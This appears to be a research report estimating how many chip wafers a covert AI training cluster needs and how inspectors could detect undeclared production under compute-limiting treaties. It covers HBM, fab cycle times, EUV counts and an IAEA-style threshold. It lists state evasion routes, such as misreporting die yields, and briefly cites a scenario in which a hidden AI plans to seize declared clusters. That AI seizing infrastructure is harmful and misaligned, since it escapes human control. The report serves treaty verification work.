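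Logic became scarce in 2026, when most of the main accelerator families moved to TSMC's 3 nm process. In March, Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take just under 60 per cent of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. They described CoWoS as "tight but easing". These shares are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10 per cent, which covers 3 nm and 5 nm wafers together and leaves out CPUs and network chips. But they mean that AI companies can no longer get many more 3 nm wafers just by outbidding phone makers.

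Logic has joined memory as a bottleneck. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described both as particularly tight in May. The memory shortage may last longer. TSMC's chief executive expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix said the memory shortage could continue until 2030. Both industries cut investment in 2023 and 2024, and a new fab takes years to build.

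A worldwide shortage would not necessarily stop a treaty violator, because a hidden project needs only a small share of world output. Which components the state can make at home matters more.

### Huawei's shortage of memory

In their September 2025 report on Huawei, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's dies would be enough for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. They forecast production of only about 300,000 because of the shortage of memory.

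Until then Huawei had relied on a stockpile. The report estimates that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month after the United States announced export controls in December 2024, before the controls took full effect. Afterwards, companies got more stacks into China by shipping them in packages with non-functional chips. Patel and colleagues observed that the Chinese government had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This suggests that the Chinese government also saw memory as the main constraint.

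China's best hope for a domestic supply of HBM is CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, but progress seems to have been slower. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) said that CXMT planned to start production even though as few as 20 per cent of its chips were usable. Popa puts the usable share at 20 to 30 per cent and the start of production within two months.

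*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume at the end of November. It also reports that Huawei is shipping its own HBM, but doesn't name the manufacturer. The HBM could come from old stock, a foreign supplier or an unannounced Chinese production line. Inspectors would need to know which, because only a production line could keep supplying new accelerators indefinitely.

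Chinese HBM takes more wafers to make because yields are low. A cluster of 150,000 H100-equivalents built from 910Cs needs about 200,000 packages, allowing for packaging losses, which together require 1.6 million HBM stacks. Those stacks would take between 96,000 and 144,000 memory wafers at CXMT's yields, or about 41,000 at SK Hynix's yield. The cluster would need 13,000 logic wafers at the 7 nm base rate.

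CXMT already processes about 250,000 wafers a month for ordinary memory, which is enough, but in September 2025 it lacked much of the equipment needed to turn them into HBM, especially for making through-silicon vias and stacking the dies. Patel and colleagues consider CXMT's conversion to HBM inevitable, and estimate that China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity. Memory is therefore likely to limit China's output only temporarily. The forecast output of 2 million stacks a year, which CXMT seems to have missed in 2026, would be enough for a cluster of about 190,000 H100-equivalents.

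### Should a treaty count memory and packaging instead?

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, and TSMC does most of the packaging. Advanced logic is just as concentrated, so the small number of suppliers is not much of a reason to count HBM and packaging rather than logic wafers.

A better argument is that HBM and advanced packaging have few uses outside AI, so a missing quantity is easier to notice. On Epoch AI's figures, the 4,300 logic wafers for the 150,000 cluster were about 0.1 per cent of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2025. The packaging wafers were about 1 per cent of that year's CoWoS capacity, roughly ten times the share for logic. The HBM would be worth roughly 0.5 per cent of the market at $12 to $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumes for an older generation.

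Epoch AI's accounts have already revealed one large hidden purchase. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch could not attribute 36 per cent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four American designers. That share fell to 15 per cent in the next quarter. The higher share coincided with Chinese companies' stockpiling, and Samsung's 7 million stacks would explain more than half of the unattributed HBM. A smaller purchase would be harder to detect. The 1.6 million stacks for the Ascend cluster would have been only 4 or 5 per cent of the market in the last quarter of 2024, probably too little to distinguish from errors in the estimates. Inspectors with access to the manufacturers' records could detect such purchases more easily.

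Counting finished HBM stacks would be more useful than counting memory wafers. HBM comes from the same fabs as the memory in phones and laptops, so CXMT could use a few weeks of its output for a secret cluster without starting any extra wafers. The steps that distinguish HBM from other memory come later. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains that every generation of HBM needs through-silicon vias, made with much the same equipment. Inspectors could therefore monitor that equipment and the machines that stack the dies. They would have to cover packaging companies as well as memory makers, because Chinese firms such as JCET are developing these steps separately from CXMT.

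Advanced packaging may become harder to monitor as more companies offer it. TSMC has already outsourced some CoWoS work to other packaging firms, and Google and Amazon have started to use an alternative from Intel. Packaging capacity can also grow quickly. TSMC's capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

Stockpiles complicate any of these counts because a state can store HBM until it has enough logic dies to use it, or store logic dies until it has enough HBM. A treaty would need an inventory of both when it began.

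### Could a violator do without HBM?

The main objection to relying on HBM as a limit is that accelerators can use slower memory, such as the GDDR in gaming graphics cards. GDDR sits outside the package and does not need CoWoS, so a state that built accelerators this way would avoid limits on both HBM and advanced packaging.

Nvidia has designed such a chip for AI, the Rubin CPX. It has 128 GB of GDDR7, more memory than an H100, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. Each second, it can do 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations but move only 2 terabytes of data. The standard Rubin does 33,300 trillion operations and moves 20.5 terabytes, so it has about six times as much bandwidth for each operation.

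Patel argues that most of a chip's arithmetic units would sit idle waiting for data if it used ordinary memory, but he was discussing inference, and training makes lighter demands on memory. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 2,700 operations for every byte moved to or from memory. A standard Rubin needs only about 240 operations per byte to stay busy. With a sixth of the bandwidth it would need about 1,500, so these large multiplications still would not have to wait for data.

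Other steps in training do little arithmetic and would slow down in proportion to the memory. There seems to be no public measurement of how much a whole training run would slow down, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. If memory speed limits a share m of the original running time, and the new memory is k times slower relative to the chip's arithmetic, the run takes 1 − m + mk times as long. The table applies this to the 150,000 cluster for two illustrative values of m, starting from 40 per cent utilisation and 4,300 logic wafers.

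| Memory speed | Utilisation if m is 10% | Logic wafers | Utilisation if m is 25% | Logic wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 36% | 4,700 | 32% | 5,400 |
| A quarter | 31% | 5,600 | 23% | 7,500 |
| A sixth (similar to Rubin CPX) | 27% | 6,500 | 18% | 9,700 |

On these assumptions, giving up HBM would increase the number of logic wafers by 50 to 125 percent. Using ordinary DDR5 memory would increase it much more. Patel estimates that DDR5 provides 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in the space where one HBM4 stack provides 2.5 terabytes a second, or about 20 to 40 times as much. At DDR5's speed, even the large matrix multiplications would have to wait for data.

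Reinforcement learning would slow down more. Patel and colleagues consider GDDR unsuitable for modern reinforcement learning and for serving models at scale. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning made up a fifth of the operations and occupied about 116,000 H100s for 100 days. If utilisation fell to a sixth along with memory speed, it would need about 690,000. The whole run would then need more than 800,000 H100s, or about 23,000 logic wafers, even if ordinary training did not slow down.

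Denying a violator HBM would therefore make a secret cluster considerably more expensive, especially for reinforcement learning, but would not make ordinary training impossible. A limit on HBM would work best alongside a count of logic wafers. Inspectors who counted only HBM stacks would miss a cluster built with GDDR, even though it would use more logic wafers than one built with HBM.

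## How many months of fab output does a cluster represent?

A state that has enough memory and packaging still has to wait for its logic wafers. The time from the first wafer start to the last finished accelerator is:

t = W ÷ s + f + b

As before, W is the number of wafers the cluster needs and s is the fab's wafer starts per month. The cycle time is f months, and packaging and test take b months. The fab starts the last wafer after W ÷ s months, and that wafer needs another f + b months to become working accelerators. The formula assumes the packaging lines keep pace with the fab.

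Only the first term depends on the size of the cluster. The other two add up to roughly half a year, even for a single wafer.

### How long a wafer takes

Each pattern that a fab prints on a wafer needs its own mask and a similar round of etching, cleaning, deposition and inspection. Engineers therefore estimate cycle time by multiplying the number of masks by the average days per mask.

Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley, put that average at 1 to 1.5 days in Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, with 0.8 days at the best fabs. The engineering site EmbeddedRelated compared his range with other industry figures, some as high as 2.5 days, and estimated 1 to 2 days, more likely toward the upper end.

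Wafers spend most of this time waiting. They usually travel in lots of 25, and the queues at the machines grow as the fab gets busier. A lightly loaded fab can approach the raw processing time, which might suit a violator that needs few wafers. For the 150,000 cluster on a 5 nm process, cutting wafer starts from 5,000 to 4,000 a month would lengthen production by only about a week, and the shorter queues could save more time than that.

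TSMC does not publish its mask counts, but outside estimates are fairly close to one another. For the 5 nm process, SemiWiki estimates 70 masks, about 15 of them for EUV machines. The chip-design software company Cadence estimates about 75, and TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* gives 81. For 7 nm without EUV, SemiWiki estimates 78. Before that process reached volume production, Semiconductor Engineering expected 80 to 85.

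| Process | Masks | Cycle time at 1 day per mask | At 1.5 days | At 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm with EUV | 70–81 | 70–81 days | 105–122 days | 140–162 days |
| 7 nm without EUV | 78–85 | 78–85 days | 117–128 days | 156–170 days |

The 5 nm process has fewer masks, despite its denser circuits, because each EUV exposure replaces more than three exposures on older machines. Cadence estimates that the process would have needed over 100 masks without EUV.

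SMIC probably needs more masks at 7 nm than TSMC did. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a phone processor made on SMIC's newest process and found signs of quadruple patterning in the finest wiring. TSMC's comparable 6 nm process needs only double patterning there. In quadruple patterning, the fab prints one set of lines, then repeatedly deposits and etches material to turn each line into four. Much of this work happens between exposures, so the mask count understates it.

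The base case is 1.5 days per mask, with 75 masks at 5 nm and 85 at 7 nm, which gives cycle times of about 16 and 18 weeks. Both are within the 14 to 20 weeks that the Semiconductor Industry Association gave for advanced processes in a 2021 text reprinted by EMSNow.

Packaging and testing take another ten weeks in Epoch AI's central estimate. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final testing of the dies take about eight more. The fixed delay, f + b, is therefore about 6 months at 5 nm and 6.5 months at 7 nm. With the most and least favourable figures above, it could range from four to nine months.

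### Months for each cluster

The table shows how many months each of the three reference clusters takes, from the first wafer start to the last accelerator. It applies the formula to the base-case wafer counts from earlier sections.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Wafers | 1,000 starts a month | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 at 5 nm | 4,300 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
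| 500,000 at 5 nm | 14,300 | 20.3 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 1.7 million at 5 nm | 48,600 | 54.6 | 15.7 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| 150,000 at 7 nm | 13,000 | 19.5 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| 500,000 at 7 nm | 43,300 | 49.8 | 15.2 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.7 million at 7 nm | 147,000 | 153.5 | 35.9 | 13.9 | 9.4 |

For the smallest cluster, nearly all the time is the fixed six-month delay between starting a wafer and finishing its accelerators. A 5 nm fab with 5,000 starts a month begins all 4,300 wafers in 26 days, so the last accelerators appear almost a month after the first. Doubling the size of the fab would save 13 days. It would bring the 1.7-million-accelerator cluster forward by almost five months, because that cluster spends more time waiting for wafer starts than in the fixed delay.

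At 5,000 starts a month, the two parts are equal for a cluster of about a million H100-equivalents at 5 nm, or 380,000 at 7 nm. For much smaller clusters, an inspector's estimate of the fab's capacity has little effect on the predicted delivery date, but it does determine how many more clusters the inspector would expect could follow.

A violator does not have to wait for the last accelerator before it starts training. Suppose a 7 nm fab has only 1,000 starts a month and each accelerator joins the run as soon as it arrives. The fab delivers about 380 H100-equivalents a day, so the chip time accumulated after x days of deliveries is:

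½ × 380 × x²

The reference run needs 14.5 million H100-days, which the chips from this fab would provide 276 days after deliveries begin. Including the fixed delay, the run would end between 15 and 16 months after the first wafer start. By then, the fab would have delivered only about 105,000 H100-equivalents, and it would need another four months to complete the full cluster of 150,000. At 20 per cent utilisation instead of 40, the run would end about 19 months after the first wafer start. A small fab is therefore more dangerous than the first column of the table suggests, though the violator would have to keep adding chips to its cluster during the run.

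### A fab that starts slowly

The table describes a fab already working at full speed. A new fab, or an old one that switches to a new process, starts fewer wafers at first and gets fewer good dies from each. As an illustration, let starts rise in a straight line from zero to the full rate over twelve months, while yield rises from half its final value to the whole. After x months, up to twelve, the fab's output in months of full production is:

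x² ÷ 48 + x³ ÷ 864

After twelve months, the fab has done 3 + 2 = 5 months' worth of work, so the ramp can delay a project by at most seven months. The next table shows the delay in months for each case.

| Cluster | 1,000 starts a month | 5,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 at 5 nm | 7.0 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 500,000 at 5 nm | 7.0 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 1.7 million at 5 nm | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
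| 150,000 at 7 nm | 7.0 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 500,000 at 7 nm | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 1.7 million at 7 nm | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

If a 5 nm fab were still ramping up to 5,000 wafer starts a month, the smallest cluster would take 11.6 months instead of 6.9. It would also need about 6,600 wafers instead of 4,300, because early wafers yield fewer good dies. An inspector who assumed the mature rate of 35 H100-equivalents per wafer for all 6,600 would overestimate the cluster's size by about 50%.

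The true delay is probably somewhat longer, because cycle times are also longer when a process is new. At 2 days per mask instead of 1.5, each wafer would take another five or six weeks.

Twelve months is a plausible ramp for an experienced company. According to Global Semi Research, TSMC is converting part of an older plant to 3 nm and aims to add 25,000 wafers a month there within a year. A first-time producer could take much longer, and the maximum delay would grow in proportion, from seven months to 14 for a two-year ramp of the same shape. But a state that diverts wafers from a fab already in full production has no ramp.

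### How small a cluster is beside world output

Using its revenue method, Epoch AI estimates TSMC's output in the 5 nm family at 576,000 wafers for the fourth quarter of 2025 ($10.08 billion in revenue at $17,500 per wafer). The table shows all four quarters of 2025, along with a separate SemiAnalysis count of 3 nm wafers.

| Quarter of 2025 | 5 nm-class wafers (Epoch AI) | 3 nm wafers (Epoch AI) | 3 nm wafers (SemiAnalysis) |
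|---|---|---|---|
| First | 442,000 | 244,000 | 215,000 |
| Second | 533,000 | 302,000 | 285,000 |
| Third | 617,000 | 332,000 | 300,000 |
| Fourth | 576,000 | 400,000 | 385,000 |

In the last quarter, TSMC finished about 6,300 5 nm-class wafers a day. The 4,300 wafers for the 150,000 cluster therefore equal about 16 hours of output. The 500,000 cluster would take a little over two days, and the 1.7 million cluster about eight days.

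A loss of this size is far too small to detect from revenue figures. Epoch AI estimates that a 5 nm wafer sells for $16,000 to $19,000, so the true output for the quarter could be between about 530,000 and 630,000 wafers. The difference would supply 23 clusters of 150,000 H100s. At 3 nm, the two sets of estimates differ by 4 to 13 per cent, and the smallest gap is 15,000 wafers. Rubin systems equal to 150,000 H100s would need less than a third of that, roughly 4,100 wafers at Patel's rate of 55,000 per gigawatt.

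The same method gives a rough estimate for 2026. 黃 (2026) reports in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* that TSMC's revenue reached $46.72 billion in the third quarter, with 28 per cent of wafer revenue from 5 nm and 33 per cent from 3 nm. If wafers bring in about 85 per cent of all revenue, roughly what Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply, and wafer prices are unchanged, TSMC sold around 635,000 wafers at 5 nm and 655,000 at 3 nm that quarter.

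The revenue-based estimate for 3 nm looks too high. Wccftech cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month for the second quarter, or at most 525,000 for the quarter. It also reports a 15 per cent price increase, which would lower the estimate to about 570,000. Growth between the two quarters may explain some of the remaining difference.

7 nm production accounted for 10 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At an illustrative $10,000 a wafer, that revenue represents about 400,000 wafers, so the 13,000 needed for the smallest cluster would be three days' output.

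An auditor therefore needs access to the fab. The 4,300 wafers were 0.2 per cent of TSMC's 5 nm-class output for 2025, so an annual count would have to be accurate to better than 0.2 per cent to detect them. SMIC would be easier to audit because, if it processes 20,000 7 nm wafers a month, the 13,000 needed for a 150,000-chip cluster are more than 5 per cent of a year's output.

Counting the unfinished wafers inside a fab would not be precise enough either. The number of wafers in progress equals the start rate multiplied by the cycle time (Little's law). At 6,300 wafers a day and a cycle time of 112 days, TSMC would have about 700,000 wafers of the 5 nm class in progress. A one-day change in the average cycle time would change that number by 6,300, more than the cluster needs.

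Records of individual wafers are more promising. According to EmbeddedRelated, each wafer typically carries an identification mark, and a database stores a map of which dies passed their tests. Inspectors could match these records against blank wafers bought and finished wafers shipped, if they could trust the database.

Inspectors would also have to check the test results, because a fab could report good dies as defective while accounting for every wafer. A fab that starts 20,000 H100 wafers a month, with 60 candidate dies on each, could keep 144,000 good dies a year by reporting a die yield of 59 per cent when the true figure is 60. That is nearly enough for the 150,000-GPU cluster. Inspectors would need to retest a sample of the rejected dies or watch the fab destroy them.

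### Capacity in lithography machines

Counting machines is an alternative to counting wafers. In his March 2026 interview, Patel estimated that it takes about 3.5 EUV machines to make a gigawatt of Rubin systems a year. Each of the 55,000 3 nm wafers passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1 million passes. The 5 nm wafers and the memory bring the total to about 2 million. He assumed that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time:

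75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 591,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 machines

The arithmetic is correct, apart from a little rounding up. The weakest input is the 900,000 passes for everything other than 3 nm logic, which Patel did not break down. At SemiWiki's estimate of 15 passes each, the 6,000 wafers at 5 nm account for only 90,000 passes. The 170,000 memory wafers would need almost five passes each to make up the rest. If they needed only two, the answer would fall to about 2.6 machines.

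A gigawatt of Rubin chips can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 2 million H100s, so Patel's rate can be converted to the reference clusters. The table's last column instead counts only the logic wafers for H100s, at 15 EUV passes per wafer. A machine-year is one machine working for a year.

| Cluster | Machine-years for Rubin systems, including memory | Machine-years for H100 logic dies only |
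|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 500,000 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 1.7 million | 3.0 | 1.2 |

One EUV machine could make all the EUV exposures for the 150,000-H100 cluster in 40 days. In a year, it could expose enough wafers for nearly 1.4 million H100s. Making the chips would also require older lithography machines for the other 55 or so masks, and the usual equipment for etching, deposition and inspection. Patel puts the number of EUV machines in use at only 250 to 300, each costing $300 million to $400 million, so inspectors could realistically keep track of every one. They probably should, because a single missing machine could make the EUV exposures for a cluster of any of the three sizes within about 15 months of operation.

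Machine counts give a looser limit for a fab without EUV. Semiconductor Engineering describes a theoretical fab with 50 lithography machines for 50,000 wafer starts a month, or one machine for every 1,000 starts. But the same article says the best deep-ultraviolet machines of the time could process 275 wafers an hour. With 90 per cent uptime and 85 masks per wafer, one such machine could support about 2,100 starts a month if the rest of the fab kept up. An inspector who found ten of them in an undeclared fab should allow for up to 21,000 wafer starts a month. At that rate, the fab would start all the 7 nm wafers for the 150,000 cluster in less than three weeks.

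## How much undeclared production would threaten a compute-limiting treaty?

The smallest amount of secret production that matters could be a few wafers or a few hundred thousand, depending on what the treaty limits. Some drafts ban every training run above a fixed number of operations. Another approach is to assume that a party will probably hide some chips, and to rely on the hidden stock being tiny compared with the declared one. A government may also want to know whether a rival could secretly match the best AI systems, whatever the treaty allows. A hidden cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the strictest proposed ban more than a thousandfold in 100 days, yet it counts as a manageable risk in the scenario that figure comes from.

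### A fixed ceiling on training

Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 290 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 100 days. At the base rates, making that many H100s takes eight 5 nm wafers, and making chips with the same total computing power at 7 nm takes 25. One missing lot of 25 wafers at either node would therefore be enough to reach the prohibition threshold. TSMC's 5 nm lines finished eight wafers about every two minutes at the end of 2025.

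The draft also bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a single 5 nm wafer yields twice that many. A site at this limit could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need five years to reach 10^24. To reach 10^24 in about 100 days, a violator would have to link about 18 such sites.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an already trained model. 29 H100s could reach that limit in 100 days, and making them takes less than one 5 nm wafer. A low limit makes sense because a state that already has a strong model's weights does not have to train one from scratch.

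A training run that exceeds the treaty's ceiling would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they chose a low ceiling because setting it too high could do enormous harm. Some models that anyone can download already exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate used about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5×10^24. A state that secretly made eight wafers of accelerators might therefore train nothing better than a model it could have downloaded, unless its training methods had improved. Matching the compute of gpt-oss-120B would take about 41 wafers at 5 nm, which is still far too few to detect in a production audit.

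Other drafts set much higher ceilings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in the 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues with those in three others from that year, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. Two of the four proposals also limit a cluster's speed. The table converts each prohibition into wafers, assuming a 100-day run for limits on total training compute and 16-bit arithmetic for limits on speed.

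| Proposal | Prohibited above | H100s | 5 nm wafers | 7 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 8 | 25 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 83 | 250 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 290 | 870 |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 2,900 | 8,700 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 289,000 | 8,300 | 25,000 |

Where a proposal has both kinds of limit, the speed limit matters more for counting wafers. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 operations, while one at Aguirre's limit would need about nine and a half months.

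The number of wafers needed for a violation varies a thousandfold across the proposals. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could hope to notice the undeclared production. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to track every wafer and die individually or focus on detecting chips in use.

### A small share of a large declared stock

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a different approach, a 2029 deal in which the United States and China make all AI research public and let declared computing power keep growing under inspection. In this scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research and development. The hidden project has about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent of the world total. Declared researchers have about 200 times as much compute as the hidden project.

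In the scenario, China gets its hidden chips by diverting them from the existing supply before the deal begins, not by making them in a secret fab. The scenario's modellers estimate that a competent effort, started a year in advance, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find some of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, gives a simpler figure, with inspectors tracing 98.5 per cent of chips. With a world stock of 200 million, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 3 million, six times the size of the hidden project in the scenario.

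The argument that a hidden project would progress slowly depends on compute being a main driver of AI progress, since the project could copy published methods but would still need chips. The AI Futures Project therefore wants declared progress to come mostly from more compute, and it expects compulsory publication to discourage companies from investing in better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that hidden chips would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that a state would have no good reason to try.

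This result assumes that inspectors control new production from the start, so the hidden stock cannot grow. Undeclared wafers would break that assumption, but it would take many of them to change the result. Doubling the hidden project would take another 14,300 wafers at 5 nm, and declared researchers would still have 100 times as much compute. Raising the hidden share to 1 per cent of the world's stock would take about 43,000 wafers.

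One reader of the scenario argued on the AI Futures Project's blog that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing and cheating even if its hidden project never won. China would get that benefit even without hidden chips, so the objection has little bearing on how many wafers matter, though it does weaken the claim about incentives. A state that already had another reason to sign might see even a small chance of winning as a bonus, unless it feared the consequences if inspectors found the project.

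A more troubling objection, raised in a discussion that included the AI Futures Project, is that the plan creates many targets worth capturing. A state that secretly built the smartest AI could use it to plan the seizure of a few per cent of the declared clusters, then connect it to an economy already full of robots and drones. If that is possible, the danger depends less on the ratio of hidden to declared compute than on whether the hidden project can build a better model at all. In 100 days, 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 1.7×10^27 operations, more than were used to train GPT-6 Astra. However, the declared AIs in the scenario would eventually be much stronger than Astra, so the hidden project would still have to overtake them with far fewer chips.

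The same commenter asked why governments with enough political will for this plan would not instead destroy fabs, EUV machines and many existing chips. A member of the project replied that this might be as good or better, but that it would make hidden chips more important. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A, but under a long shutdown it might keep improving its methods through the 2030s and be a few years from automating AI research by 2040. The commenter doubted that either government would try this, because both would be afraid of AI and he put the chance of spies discovering the project at over 70 per cent. Another participant answered that each country could still gain power by building an AI somewhat stronger than was best for everyone.

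If the danger depends on the hidden share of the world's stock, then it takes fewer missing wafers to threaten a treaty that shrinks the declared stock than one that lets it grow. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents takes 2,900 wafers at 5 nm or 8,700 at 7 nm. The scenario's world stock of 200 million is a forecast. If the stock were only the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted, each treated as one H100-equivalent, a hidden project with the same 0.25 per cent share would have about 50,000, which would take 1,450 wafers at 5 nm.

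### Parity with the frontier

Defence ministries would probably think in terms of parity, though treaty drafts rarely use it as a formal limit. The amount of undeclared production that would threaten a treaty then depends on whether the violator has to match a single model, such as GPT-6 Astra, or a leading company's whole fleet.

If a treaty froze the frontier completely, a violator would need to match one known model and could take its time. The threshold for undeclared production would then be enough chips for a single training run, with some allowance for experiments. If declared companies kept advancing, the violator would need something closer to a leading company's chip fleet, because its rivals would have trained another model by the time it had copied one.

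Parity is also a less useful test for a signatory that already has frontier models. Such a state starts at parity, so inspectors need to worry about how far it can go beyond those models. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They thought the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up if the two countries paused together without enforcing the limits elsewhere.

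### The limits compared

The table shows how many wafers correspond to each kind of limit at the base rates. The months run from the first wafer start to the last finished accelerator, for a fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month.

| What the violator needs | H100-equivalents | 5 nm wafers | 7 nm wafers | Months at 5 nm | Months at 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed ceiling** | | | | | |
| Scher and colleagues' site limit | 16 | Less than 1 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
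| 10^24 FLOP in 100 days | 290 | 8 | 25 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| **Share of declared compute** | | | | | |
| 1 per cent of 20.2 million | 202,000 | 5,800 | 17,500 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Hidden project in *AI 2040* | 500,000 | 14,300 | 43,300 | 8.9 | 15.2 |
| **Parity with the frontier** | | | | | |
| 10^27 FLOP in 100 days | 289,000 | 8,300 | 25,000 | 7.7 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 48,600 | 147,000 | 15.7 | 35.9 |
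| OpenAI's fleet, forecast for end of 2026 | 7 million | 200,000 | 606,000 | 46 | 128 |

The cluster in the 1 per cent row is more than 12,000 times larger than the one in the smallest row, but at 5 nm it takes almost the same time because of the fixed delay. A stricter limit therefore makes an inspector's job harder, while a violator would finish only slightly sooner.

Matching a leading company's current fleet looks out of reach for a hidden project. The 200,000 wafers in the last row equal about 9 per cent of TSMC's 5 nm-class output in 2025. Making the fleet's chips at 7 nm would take SMIC's entire 7 nm output for two and a half years, if it processes 20,000 of those wafers a month.

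### Could a wafer count work like the nuclear "significant quantity"?

Nuclear inspectors also have to decide how much missing material matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which inspectors cannot rule out that a state could make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The agency sets a target for how soon inspectors should detect the loss of that amount, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components.

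| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

A treaty could define a significant quantity of wafers in the same way. Negotiators would have to choose the amount of training they most want to prevent, then work out the fewest wafers that could supply it. The base rates are averages, so a cautious inspector should assume a higher yield. For the reference run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the quantity might be 3,000 wafers at 5 nm, assuming a die yield of 85 per cent, and 8,700 at 7 nm, assuming 60 per cent. A violator would need more wafers at 7 nm because each supplies less computing power, much as it would need more low-enriched uranium than highly enriched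 uranium.

The time to detect a loss would depend on how far along the production line it occurs. The next table uses the 5 nm cycle time of 16 weeks and Epoch AI's figure of 10 weeks for packaging and testing.

| What goes missing | Weeks until the accelerators are ready | Weeks until a 100-day run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers | 26 | 40 |
| Finished wafers | 10 | 24 |
| Finished accelerators | 0 | 14 |

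Following the IAEA's logic, inspectors might reconcile records for blank wafers twice a year and for finished wafers every two months. Finished accelerators would need almost continuous monitoring. Inspectors would have some extra time that nuclear inspectors lack, because they could still find the cluster and stop a training run before it ends. But unlike the plutonium in a bomb, the chips can be reused in the next run.

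Wafer counting has an advantage over nuclear accounting because inspectors can count wafers exactly, and honest records should show none missing. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles it as liquid and powder, which inspectors can only measure with some error. If a plant separates 8 tonnes a year and the error is 1 per cent, the accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The weak point in wafer accounting is die testing, where a fab could hide working dies by exaggerating its losses, much as a plutonium plant could hide material by overstating the residue in its pipes.

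The comparison with plutonium fails because the wafer threshold would keep changing. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, and although critics have long argued that a skilled designer needs less than 8 kg, the right figure does not fall every year. The number of wafers needed for a dangerous model depends on chip design, yield and training methods, all of which change. A treaty would have to revise its significant quantity regularly, and parties with different interests in the result would have to negotiate each revision.

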